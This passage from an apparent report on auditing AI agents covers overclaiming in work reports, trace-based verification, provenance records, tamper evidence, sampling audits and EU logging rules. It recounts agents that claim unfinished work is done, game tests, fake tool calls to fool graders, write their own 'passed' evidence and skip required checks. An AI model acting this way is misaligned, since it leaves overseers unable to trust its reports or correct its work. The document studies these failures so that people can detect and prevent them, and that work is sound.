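| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues emphasise that incomplete reviews were still misleading when subagents were used, and that those from the Claude models became more so. That matters to someone who already knows a review is incomplete. A manager who receives a report usually doesn't know, so the last row of the table is more useful to them. It shows that using subagents reduced the number of misleading reports by about a third, because many more reviews were complete.

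The remaining incomplete reviews may also have been harder to report accurately, because an agent that missed two of 240 files could overlook the gap more easily than one that missed 100. Still, the main agent has to combine reports from subagents whose work it didn't watch, so a company should count the files itself.

### Reports from real coding work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) also examined reports from ordinary work in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, and compared the reports' claims with the records of each session. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%), and 100 of those reports had more than one.

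Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes beyond what they establish. This is broader than an overclaim, because it includes wrong numbers and unsupported explanations. To see what kinds of errors occur, they separately examined 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported:

| Error | Share of claims | Example from a coding session | A similar error on the invoice |
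|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong place | "Query sent to supplier", when the email is still a draft |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | It reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten | It reports three delivery notes when there are two |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | It named one component as the cause of silent audio without isolating it | It says that freight explains the 2,000 euros without checking |
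| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | It reported that a new version was running well, based on a check of the old one | It cites a check of the old invoice as proof that the corrected one is right |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims contain more than one kind of error. The shares cover only errors that users noticed and agents admitted, so the mix of errors across all reports could be different. A user is more likely to notice that a feature doesn't work than that an explanation is wrong.

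The agents had done much of the work they reported. The one that wrote "Done" had combined the changes and passed 225 tests, but it had put the changes in the wrong place, so the developer's request remained unfinished. A reviewer who saw only the test results would probably have accepted the report. Dealing with an unfaithful claim took the user an average of 4.3 further turns. The recorded agent activity averaged 12.7 minutes, although half of the cases took under six.

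A careful report would include both what the agent achieved and the limits of that achievement. In another session, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program the plugin was meant for, then assured the user that the plugin would start normally. It hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported that the limited test passed and that it had not yet checked startup in the real program.

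*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) used the same collection to measure how much of an agent's work appears in its report. Across 5,115 sessions, the final report referred to an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so most of this omission is unavoidable, and nobody would want a report that listed every file the agent opened. But with so little reported, a manager can't reconstruct the work from the report, and its few claims need to cover the steps that matter.

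When an agent had departed from its stated plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the work it had done. This held after the researchers allowed for the lengths of the plan, the report and the record of actions. The measure is coarse, because it compares only broad types of action, such as reading and writing, and most reports contain few claims. For the invoice, the finding still suggests checking whether the agent did what it planned. If it planned to search the legal archive and then didn't, its report may be more likely to imply that it did.

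Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims, but their model judge was too unreliable. It agreed with a human reader on 56% of 99 claims, and it accepted 67% of them while the human accepted 36%. They therefore drew no conclusion from the judge's finding that 35.3% of claims lacked support. Their examples are more informative. In one, an agent reported that all tests passed when it had searched the test files but never run them.

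A third study, *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), had coding agents build or improve other agents for a customer. In 9 of 61 final reports, the coding agents made claims of completion that the records contradicted. None of the reports that admitted partial failure contained a claim like this. In 13 of the 33 runs where a coding agent added features to an existing agent and delivered a result, the new version also reported outcomes that its own logs or data contradicted.

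| Study | Reports examined | What the study counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | 1,140 reviews set as tests | False claims of a complete review | 35.9% of runs |
| Yang and colleagues | 435 reports from real sessions | At least one contradicted or unsupported claim | 37.2% of reports |
| *AgentSWE* | 61 reports from agents building or improving other agents | Claims of completion that the records contradict | 14.8% of reports |
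| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | 5,115 real sessions | Actions that the report mentions | 9.4% of actions |

The first two percentages are close by coincidence, since one covers a single kind of false claim in demanding tests and the other covers many kinds in ordinary sessions. The results from Yang and colleagues and those from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't confirm each other independently, because both groups drew on the same collection.

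Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the earlier records. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of its flags were right. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 59.7%, and 78.8% of its flags were right. The researchers warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, so it could do worse against independent labels. FaithDetector also sometimes requires too much proof. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards, even though the command normally creates it.

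### How far the coding results apply to office work

Most of this evidence comes from programming, and Yang and colleagues caution that nobody has tested whether their results apply to work inside companies, even software work. The developers recorded in SWE-chat worked on public projects and chose to share their sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for records of other kinds of computer work so they could repeat their study, but one collection they considered contained the agents' actions but not the agents' descriptions of them.

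Some evidence comes from outside programming. Two of the five OverclaimBench tasks involve documents, and agents read the smallest share of the material in those two. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined false claims of success in AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks in everyday personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signalled when they had finished, 75.8% of failures came with a false claim of success. Some of these agents had looked up information, changed nothing and then said the task was complete.

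That percentage covers only failed tasks. If an agent failed on 20% of its invoices and falsely reported success on 75.8% of those, about 15% of all its invoices would carry a false report. The rate varied from 13% to 89% between models within each benchmark, so a company would need to measure the rate for the model it uses.

False reports could be more or less harmful in office work than in programming. A developer can often run a program and see that it doesn't work, as the user with the hanging plugin did. A purchasing manager may have no such test for "I searched the legal archive", and may learn of the mistake only when the supplier produces a signed amendment. But payments and bookings leave clear records in company software, so some claims about office work are easier to check than a claim that a program works under all conditions.

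### Why training might encourage false reports

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which scores an agent's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sees only the final report, an agent can earn a high score either by finishing the work or by convincingly claiming that it has. Smyth and colleagues suggest that this may be why agents overclaim.

A simple model shows how the incentive works. Suppose a grader gives 1 point to a report that it accepts as complete, 0 to a false claim that it catches, and *h* to an honest report of incomplete work. If *d* is the chance of catching a false claim, an agent that hasn't finished gains by overclaiming when

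1 − *d* > *h*.

Suppose a grader gives one point for work it accepts as finished, half a point for an honest report of unfinished work, and nothing for a false claim it catches. If it catches 10% of false claims, an overclaim averages 0.9 points, while an honest report scores 0.5. If the grader also reads the trace and catches 90%, an overclaim averages only 0.1. The developer could instead raise the score for honest reports, but if an honest report of unfinished work scored almost a full point, the agent would have little reason to finish.

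Smyth and colleagues offer another explanation. The training tasks may have been short enough that the agent always did what it reported, so no grader had to distinguish between doing the work and claiming to have done it. The agent's reports would then differ from its work only after training, on longer and more tedious tasks. The first explanation calls for a stricter grader, and the second calls for harder training tasks. OverclaimBench tests finished models, so it can't show which explanation is right, or whether training is the cause at all.

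The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which the company attributed to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Because these tasks cannot be completed, a developer can reward honesty generously without encouraging the agent to give up on work it could have done.

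The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that change. In OverclaimBench, they still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs, and 93.6% of their reports on those runs were misleading. The remedy may still have helped, because nobody tested the same models without it. The tasks also differ, since a missing file is an obvious obstacle, while an agent with 240 readable proofs only has to keep going.

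The three Claude models in the main test falsely claimed a complete review in 65.1% of their incomplete runs, more often than the GPT-5.6 models. They failed to mention the gap without claiming a complete review in only 7.9%, compared with 45.2% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's training may have discouraged false statements more than silence, but this is a guess, since the two families differ in many other ways, including the software that ran them.

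OpenAI and Anthropic already regard false reports as a fault. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company intends its models to behave, sets the general goal of making them useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success as a misaligned behaviour. Anthropic measures false claims of completion in its reports on its Claude 5 models. The OverclaimBench results show that the models often fall short of what their developers want.

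It is unclear whether graders that check reports against traces would solve the problem. Yang and colleagues propose a test that pairs the same work with three reports: one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. A good grader should give all three the same score for the work and different scores for the report. The cautious version matters because an agent could otherwise avoid false claims by saying almost nothing.

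Agents might also learn to fool a grader that reads traces. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident in which agents expected the scoring software to inspect their traces. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A grader would therefore need a trace that the agent can't edit.

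### Checking the finished work directly

A company can also ignore the agent's account and inspect what the agent left behind. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, describe a system that does this after an agent has finished. Language models decide what to check, run the checks and review the evidence, but an ordinary program determines the verdict. For the invoice, it would work like this:

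1. One model lists the agent's claims, such as "the payment is on hold", and the software links each recorded action to its tool call.

2. Another model writes down what the task required, using the original request and basic facts about the starting state. It doesn't see the agent's report, so the agent can't make the job look smaller than it was.

3. A third model looks for gaps in those requirements and for conditions that are too strict. For example, it might point out that a payment on hold is no use if nobody has told the purchasing manager.

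4. Other models choose a check for each requirement, run it and review the result. A check might look up the payment's current status.

5. The program combines the results by fixed rules.

The system distinguishes evidence in the agent's trace from evidence in the finished work. For example, a "hold requested" tool result is part of the trace, while the payment's current status is part of the finished work. If the request later failed, the payment may not be on hold. The system won't verify the final outcome if all the evidence for it comes from the trace.

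| Verdict | When the program gives it | On the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Every required check passed with conclusive evidence | The payment is on hold and the note is in the manager's inbox |
| Supported | Every check passed, but some evidence is weaker | The payment is on hold, and the mail system's settings imply that it delivered the note |
| Partial | Some checks could not run, and the rest passed | The payment is on hold, but the system can't access the inbox |
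| Unverified | A check crashed or its result failed review, or all the evidence comes from the trace | The connection to the payment software timed out |
| Refuted | Conclusive evidence contradicts a requirement | The money has left the account |

A check that crashes or cannot be run therefore cannot count as a pass. If the program could return only "pass" or "fail", it would have to report the broken connection as one of these, and the manager might wrongly conclude that the hold was in place or that the agent had paid the invoice.

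Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. For each of 89 tasks, the system had to choose the best of five recorded attempts. The choice affected the result on only 36 tasks, because on the others the attempts had all passed or all failed. The system ranked a successful attempt first on 30 of the 36. A method that scored the written record with the same model did so on 24, and the best published version of that method, which used a different model, did so on about 28. The new system's count slightly overstates its performance, because it received credit when a successful attempt tied for first place.

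The system can also check claims while an agent is still working and return any errors it finds. This raised the number of tasks completed by an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna on all three benchmarks that the researchers tried:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Agent alone | Agent with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym, software vulnerabilities | 50 | 37 | 45 |

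Each version attempted each task only once, and the agent with checks took roughly ten times as long. The researchers didn't test whether the agent alone would have improved as much if it had spent the same extra time on the task. On Terminal-Bench, the agent with checks solved 16 tasks that the agent alone did not, but failed six that the agent alone solved.

In one case, an agent wrote a fast program for a calculation on tables of numbers, and the program passed every official benchmark test. The system tried 4,083 tables and found one, containing both very large and very small numbers, for which rounding made the program's answer wrong. Sun and colleagues describe the program as reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task intended. The agent's own later test had exposed a similar failure, but the agent delivered the program anyway.

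The system's mistakes are just as relevant to a payments office. In two of the six tasks where it chose badly, it approved a failed attempt because it had checked the work against something the agent had produced. One of its errors was on a task that asked for the fifth most relevant document in a list. The system compared the agent's answer with the agent's own ranking, which was wrong, and declared the answer verified. On the invoice, the same mistake would be to check the agreed price against a field the agent had filled in, when the check should use the signed contract.

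In two other tasks, the system rejected the only successful attempt because it read an instruction too literally. In one of them, the program had loaded a standard component that the task had not named. In the last two tasks, the system couldn't run the decisive checks. When the researchers tried a stronger model on selected tasks, it repeated a circular check and an over-literal reading, but corrected some other kinds of error.

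Checking each attempt took tens of minutes, while the agent took about three minutes to produce it. That would be excessive for a routine invoice, where a simple query can confirm that a payment is on hold. Such checking makes more sense for expensive or unusual work, such as moving a supplier's whole account to a new system.

Inspecting the finished work also can't reveal everything an agent did. Searching the legal archive changes nothing in the payment software, so the final state is the same whether or not the agent did the search. Sun and colleagues' system can check a claim about an intermediate step like this against the trace, but a false claim doesn't lower the verdict on the final result. Before the purchasing manager reads the note, a program should look up the hold in the payment software and look for the archive search in the trace. If the program finds no search, it should remove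 the claim that the agent did one.

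## Recording a workflow so that it can be audited

A program can check the trace for an archive search only if the software recorded every search and nobody has changed the record since. The check becomes harder to rely on over time, because people forget what happened and companies replace their files, rules and models.

Suppose the purchasing manager replies that the companies signed no amendment, and approves a payment of 46,000 euros. The agent pays that amount. Nine months later the supplier says the company still owes it 2,000 euros, and an auditor has to find out why the company paid 46,000.

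### The record an auditor needs

| What the auditor asks | What the record must contain |
|---|---|
| Which version of the source did the agent read? | The contract's archive number and version, with a copy of the file |
| What did the agent request? | The tool, the order number or search terms, the account it used and the time |
| What came back? | The full result, including "no matches" or an error |
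| Which rule applied? | The version of the approval policy and of the gate that enforced it |
| Who approved the payment? | The manager's identity, the exact payment she approved and the time |
| What did the agent then do? | The amount, the bank account and the payment software's confirmation |

The versions are easy to leave out. If the record holds only a link to the contract, the auditor will open the current file, which may not be the version the agent used. Similarly, if the company has since lowered the agent's approval limit from 50,000 to 40,000 euros, an earlier payment of 46,000 will look like a violation unless the record shows that the old limit applied.

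*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* proposes one basic format for every event. Each record has an identifier, a type, the person or agent who acted, the policy and its version, the time, a reference to the previous record, and signatures. Some types add their own fields, so a record of a discussion, for example, would include who disagreed. The paper also proposes a separate record whenever someone classifies an event as important or unimportant, giving the reason. Otherwise, the person or program that decides what matters could leave out an awkward event without anyone noticing.

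### What happened and what supports what

A list of events in order shows that the agent opened the supplier's email and then the contract, but not which of them justified the price. Wang and colleagues therefore describe a run as a provenance graph. Its nodes are either content, such as a contract or a claim, or events, such as a search or a payment. They define nine types of link between nodes, and five are enough for a small graph of the invoice:

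| Link | Type | Does it appear in the support view? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's email prompted the archive search | Trigger | No |
| The search returned the signed contract | Generate | No |
| The agent read the email and the contract in one step | Use | No |
| In that step it wrote "the agreed price is 46,000 euros" | Generate | No |
| The contract supports that sentence | Support | Yes |
| The payment amount came from that sentence | Derive | Yes |
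| The sentence supports making the payment | Support | Yes |
| The payment call took the amount and returned a confirmation | Use and Generate | No |
| The email may have contributed to the sentence | Candidate | Added |

The full graph records what happened and any judgements about support. A fixed procedure turns it into a smaller support view, which keeps the links about content and drops those that only describe events. The procedure also adds candidate links for possible sources that nobody has judged. The agent had the email in its context when it wrote the price, so the email gets a candidate link. The contract doesn't need one because the graph already records a judgement about it.

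An auditor checking the price can use the support view, in which the contract leads to the price and the price to the payment. Someone who wants to know why the agent searched the archive needs the full graph, because the support view omits the link from the email. Many runs can share the same support view, so nobody can use it to work out exactly what an agent did.

In Wang and colleagues' example, the procedure keeps seven of 20 links, drops the other 13 and adds four. One added link runs from an item in the agent's memory to its final answer. New evidence had contradicted that item, so the link is a warning to an auditor that discredited information may have reached the answer. The false price of 48,000 euros in the invoice agent's memory would need the same warning.

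Some links are more reliable than others. Software can log which file a step read, but a person or a model has to judge whether the file supports a claim. A citation is even less reliable because it records only the agent's assertion. Wang and colleagues recommend labelling every link with its origin and warn against giving one accuracy score to a graph that mixes logged facts with judgements.

Their nine types don't include a link between an action and the policy that permitted it, although they mention this as a possible addition. An auditor of payments would need this link, because the contract supports the price of 46,000 euros but doesn't give the agent permission to pay it.

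### Existing standards

The graph builds on PROV-DM, a data model that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. PROV-DM describes how people and programs produce things, using entities (such as a file), activities (such as a search) and agents. In PROV-DM an agent is anyone or anything responsible for an activity, so the purchasing manager would be one too. PROV-DM's relations can record that a search used one file and generated another, or that a new version replaced an old one.

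OpenTelemetry, a specification for monitoring software, can be used to track a request through several computer systems. Each operation is recorded as a span, with start and end times, and the spans that belong to one request form a trace. For the invoice, the trace could show that the archive search finished before the payment began, and which of the two was slow.

A company can use both to record events without inventing its own format. But Wang and colleagues point out that PROV-DM has no relation for stating that one piece of content supports or contradicts another. To record that the contract supports the price, a company would have to add that relation and decide who makes the judgement.

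### Following a claim back to its evidence

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that builds such a graph for human reviewers. It runs alongside a coding agent and copies the session's transcript, but doesn't decide which conclusions the agent may report. Ordinary code turns the transcript into numbered records. A second agent groups these records into steps and phases and adds links such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a claim in the final report, follow the links back to a file or test, and open the original records behind it.

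Kim and colleagues tried the program on two sessions of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. In one, the agent had to clean hourly air-quality readings and describe the typical daily pattern. Its first script crashed because a software component was missing. The graph connected the crash to the repair, the successful second run, and the tables and plot in the report. It also placed a table of missing readings next to the results, so a reviewer could judge whether the gaps mattered.

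In the other session, the agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, an established software library. After the function passed its tests, the agent checked how similar functions handle missing points on a route, then added a safeguard and another test. Its closing message reported a single passing run, but a reviewer could see from the graph which test covered the original function and which covered the safeguard. Someone reviewing the invoice might likewise learn that "price checked" referred to the price before tax, and that nobody had checked the tax.

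These examples show what a reviewer could find, but Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether reviewers found more errors with the graph than with a plain log. The graph may also be wrong, because a language model chose its groups and links. Nobody has tested whether the program builds the same graph twice from the same session. A reviewer should therefore treat a "supports" link as a suggestion about where to look, and read the contract before accepting that it supports the price.

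### What hashes, signatures and time stamps prove

If the supplier disputes the payment, the company has a motive to improve its records. An auditor needs some way to tell whether anyone has. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one. A digital signature ties a record to a secret key. An outside time stamp places the hash with an independent service, or in a public log that the company can't rewrite. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* sets out what each can establish. For the manager's approval, that would be:

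| Safeguard | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The approval on file matches the one that the software hashed | Whether the approval was ever true |
| Signature | Someone used the manager's key | Whether she used it herself, understood the payment or had authority over it |
| Reference to the previous record | The order that the software gave the records | Whether one event caused the next |
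| Outside time stamp | The hash existed by a certain time | When she gave the approval |

A hash protects a record only if the company keeps the hash somewhere else, because anyone who can edit both can replace them together. Putting each record's hash into the next record makes this harder, because a change to one record breaks every later link. But someone who controls the whole log can recompute all the hashes. Using an outside time-stamping service prevents this for records the service has already stamped.

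The hashing software also needs a standard way to write each record. If one program lists the amount before the supplier and another lists the supplier first, the same approval will produce different hashes, and the auditor will mistake the mismatch for tampering.

Time stamps leave a gap whose length depends on how often the company requests them. Suppose the log gives 15:55 as the time of the approval and 16:00 as the time of the payment, and the company stamps its records at midnight. The stamp proves that the approval record existed by midnight, but the agent could have paid without approval and someone could have created a backdated record at 22:00. Hourly stamps would shorten the gap considerably. If the order of approval and payment is critical, the software should obtain a stamp for the approval before it releases the payment.

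None of these safeguards makes a judgement correct. Wang and colleagues note that a protected graph can still contain a wrong support link. They also found no mention of tamper protection in the descriptions of the tracing systems they compared. Agent software can include such protection. Janus, for example, writes to a tamper-evident log before it permits an action.

### Events that never reached the record

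Someone who wants to hide an event can do so more easily by never recording it than by altering a record afterwards. To detect this, the company needs a list of the events that should have occurred. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* defines coverage as

C = M / N,

where *N* is the number of required events and *M* is the number of those for which the log contains a valid record. Duplicates count once.

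For the invoice, the company might require a record of each of 12 steps: receiving the invoice, reading the order, reading the delivery record, reading the policy, reading the contract, searching the legal archive, placing the hold, asking the manager, receiving her answer, recording her approval, sending the payment and receiving the confirmation. If the log contains nine of these records, coverage is 9/12, or 0.75.

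The list of 12 events must come from outside the log. A program that counted only the events in the log would find records for nine out of nine and report coverage of 1. The company could take the list from its written procedure, or compare the log with records that the agent doesn't control, such as the bank's list of payments. If a payment is on the bank's list but not in the log, the logging has failed.

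Coverage gives every event equal weight, so an average can hide a serious problem. Suppose the company processes 1,000 invoices with 12 required events each, and 120 records are missing. Coverage is 11,880/12,000, or 99%. But if all 120 missing records are approvals, 12% of the invoices have no recorded approval. The company should report coverage separately for approvals and payments.

Even full coverage doesn't show that the records are true, and it can't reveal an event that nobody expected, such as a phone call in which the manager told the supplier to send a higher invoice.

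### Why an agent must not write its own evidence

An agent that writes its own evidence can make an unsupported claim look like proof, even if it doesn't intend to deceive. If the software accepts a payment only with a record marked "price check: passed", the quickest way for the agent to finish the job is to write that record without checking the price.

This is what happened during the development of *Nidus*, when an agent marked untested features as passed. It named "governance-audit" as the source of the evidence. The developer responded with three changes:

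- The software accepts evidence only from a fixed list of sources, such as the official test program or a human reviewer.
- The server, and not the agent, computes a hash of the test files.
- A single operation runs the tests, computes the hash and submits the evidence, so an agent can't submit a result without running the tests.

The list of sources would be weak by itself, because an agent could name an approved source without having used it. The hash identifies the test files but doesn't show that anyone ran them. Combining the test and the submission in one operation does show this, provided the agent has no other way to submit evidence. The paper also assumes that the central program is secure, that the test program doesn't falsify results, and that nobody with permission to write the rules weakens them.

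To check the invoice, a program should fetch the contract, compare the prices and record the result. The agent can request the check but should not have permission to add or edit the result.

Another agent in the same project kept skipping the checks required before an expensive step in chip design. Each failed run cost $100 to $150. The agent explained, "I optimize for speed over correctness." The developer made each stage require evidence from the stages before it. A gate can therefore use a list of required events to refuse a payment while a record is missing, and the same list can be used to measure coverage afterwards.

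The developer also tested the system by trying to delete 49 items, one at a time, from a practice copy of its central record. The software blocked 32 of the deletions. It blocked all 11 deletions of links showing which part of the design met each requirement, but allowed all five deletions of connections between components, a fault the developer later fixed. The software also allowed the deletion of ten rules, because the practice copy lacked the setting that protects them. All of this evidence comes from one organisation's use of its own system, but other companies could run the same test. A payments office, for example, could try to delete an approval from a copy of its log and see whether anything stops it.

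Whoever or whatever reviews the evidence also has to be separate from the workflow under review. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* recommends that an auditing agent have its own signing keys and its own way of collecting records. The agent should also record which model and instructions it used, and people should check a sample of its findings. If the auditing agent gets all its information from the payment agent's software, a fault in that software could mislead both agents.

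### Auditing a random sample

Nobody can read the trace of every invoice, but a random sample can put a limit on how many runs are defective. If the true share of defective runs is *p*, the chance that *n* random runs contain no defect is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose a reviewer examines 300 runs and finds nothing wrong. Setting the chance to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%.

If a reviewer finds no defects in a sample of 300 runs, they can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of all runs are defective. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in 20 such samples would have no defects. At 10,000 invoices a year, a 1% rate would still mean 100 defective runs. Finding one defect in the sample would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

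This calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every defect. If the reviewer notices only a share *d*, the limit becomes roughly 0.99% divided by *d*:

| Share of defects the reviewer notices | Limit after 300 runs with no defect found |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 2.0% |

A reviewer who misses half of all defects would need about 600 clean runs to reach the limit of 1%.

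The sample must come from all the invoices the company paid, so the bank's list of payments is a better starting point than the agent's log. A sample of traces would miss any invoice that has no trace, which may be the one that most needs attention. The result applies only to the agent that produced those runs, so the company needs a new sample after a change of model or instructions.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare but expensive errors. If five of 10,000 payments went to a fraudster, a sample of 300 would have only about a 14% chance of including any of them. Random sampling also reveals little about small groups. If 10% of invoices involve a dispute, about 30 of the 300 will be disputed, and even if none of those 30 had defects, the defect rate for disputed invoices could still be as high as about 9.5%. A company should review all its largest payments and sample disputed invoices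 separately.

### How well people catch errors

The value of *d* is the hardest part of this calculation to establish. Some indirect evidence comes from AgentHallu, whose labellers agreed far more often on whether an agent run contained a hallucination than on which step was responsible. Their agreement doesn't give a value for *d*, because two people can agree and both be wrong. The labellers also had help from language models and the runs were mostly short, so a reviewer with many invoices to check and little time would probably do worse.

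A company can estimate *d* for its own reviewers by mixing runs with known defects into their work. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted defects, the best estimate of *d* is 70%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. At the low end, 300 clean runs would support a limit of only about 2.2%. The planted defects should resemble real ones, such as a genuine contract for the wrong order. Obvious errors, such as a payment of ten times the contract price, would make the estimate too high.

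How the company presents a run may also affect the result. A graph like LEDGER's could save a reviewer time by leading her from the price to the contract, but she could also miss an email that the graph left out. A company could test this by giving one group of reviewers the graph and another the plain log, with the same planted defects in both, and comparing how long each group takes and how many defects it catches.

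### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some record-keeping, but only for the systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, monitor it once it is on the market, and monitor its operation under Article 26.

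Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to keep its logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP. That may be too short for a company's own purposes, because in the example the supplier complained after nine months.

Article 12 details what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which identifies people by features such as their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The BAUER GROUP guide presents similar items as minimum requirements for every high-risk system, which is stricter than the official text. Article 12 also does not mention hashes, signatures or coverage, so a log could satisfy it and still be easy to alter.

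The high-risk rules cover the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which the National Law Review says include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They also cover AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery. The rules would probably apply to an agent that decides whether people receive a loan, but probably not to one that only pays suppliers' invoices.

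As of December 2026, neither Article 12 nor Article 26 applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| High-risk systems | Date from which the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The rules for Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains in its opening that technical standards and national supervision arrangements were late. By October, the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Companies preparing their logs now therefore have the text of the law but little official detail on how to comply.

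### Storage, privacy and review time

Storage is usually the smallest expense. If each invoice produced two megabytes of records, 100,000 invoices would take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The company can save space by storing each version of a contract once and referring to it from every run that used it. Reviewing the runs is far more expensive. At 15 minutes per run, a sample of 300 takes 75 hours, and a separate sample of 300 disputed invoices takes another 75.

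Recording more detail can make an audit harder if it gives the reviewer more to read. A sensible compromise is to store the full trace but show the reviewer only the sources, checks, approval and payment, with links to the rest. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* proposes always recording approvals, refusals, sensitive tool calls and exceptions to policy, and recording other communication when it is unusual, such as repeated failed calls.

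Privacy limits what a company can record more strictly than disk space does. A full trace can contain bank details, passwords, confidential contracts and personal messages. It protects the company from false claims, but it may also be the most damaging file the company could lose. Wang and colleagues recommend collecting less, restricting access, encrypting the records and setting deletion dates. They also point out that removing private material may remove what an auditor would need to check.

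The company can reduce that conflict by storing the contents of each record separately from the log of hashes. It can then delete a private message on schedule without breaking the chain. The auditor will still see that a record existed and where it stood in the order, but not what it contained. An outside time-stamping service also needs only the hashes. The company can combine the hashes of many records into one before sending it, which costs less and reveals less about when each payment took place, but makes the time recorded for each one less precise.

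A hash can still reveal the contents of a short, predictable record. Someone who knows the supplier and the format could compute the hash for every likely price between 40,000 and 50,000 euros and see which matches. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents this, as long as the company keeps the number private and deletes it along with the record.

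## How agents score when the whole procedure is examined

An auditor with a complete record can judge every step of a run. Many tests of agents check only whether the company's database ends up in the correct state. An agent that paid 46,000 euros would get full marks on such a test, whatever it had read or told the supplier.

### What a correct database can hide

A database stores changes to bookings, orders and payments, but not what the agent told a customer or which records it checked. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined complete runs on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks from the same family as the airline tasks used to test gates. It found serious faults in some runs that had received full marks.

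In one case, the agent told a customer that travel insurance covers a missed meeting, although the airline's policy limits cover to health and weather. In another, a customer wanted to cancel a flight from Philadelphia to New York. The agent opened three of his five bookings, mistook a trip from Newark to Orlando for the right one, and transferred him to a human without opening the booking he meant. The correct outcome was to cancel nothing, so the agent passed. Another agent changed a booking correctly but told the customer that an 11 pm flight left at 5 pm.

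### Comparing what the agent read, said and did

Cao and colleagues call their method Procedure-Aware Evaluation. For each step *t* of a run, let *P* be the rules the agent received, *D* the data its tools have returned so far, *S* what it says, and *A* the records it reads and the changes it makes. The method makes four comparisons:

| Comparison | The agent passes if, at every step | A failure on the invoice |
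|---|---|---|
| Data faithfulness | data in *S* ⊆ *D* | "The contract says 48,000 euros", when it says 46,000 |
| Policy faithfulness | policy claims in *S* ⊆ *P* | "Suppliers may raise prices by 5%", when no rule says so |
| Policy compliance | *S* and *A* satisfy *P* | It pays a changed price without a signed amendment |
| Execution consistency | action claims in *S* ↔ *A* | "The payment is on hold", when it never requested a hold |

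The sign ⊆ means "is contained in", and ↔ means that the two sides match in both directions, so an agent that makes a payment without mentioning it also fails. The agent must also retrieve the data before making a statement based on it. If it quotes a price before opening the contract, it fails even if the contract confirms the price.

Read literally, the data rule would also reject correct arithmetic. If the agent adds 20% tax to 46,000 euros and reports 55,200, it would break the rule because no tool returned that number. In practice, a model judge applies the rules and can allow for such calculations.

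Each comparison gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a single failure anywhere in the run. Cao and colleagues add two more tests, which ask whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. They then multiply all six results by *U*, the benchmark's own score:

*U*′ = *U* × *I*(data) × *I*(policy claims) × *I*(compliance) × *I*(execution) × *I*(wishes) × *I*(questions).

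One false statement reduces *U*′ to zero. A run with *U* = 1 and *U*′ = 0 is called a corrupt success.

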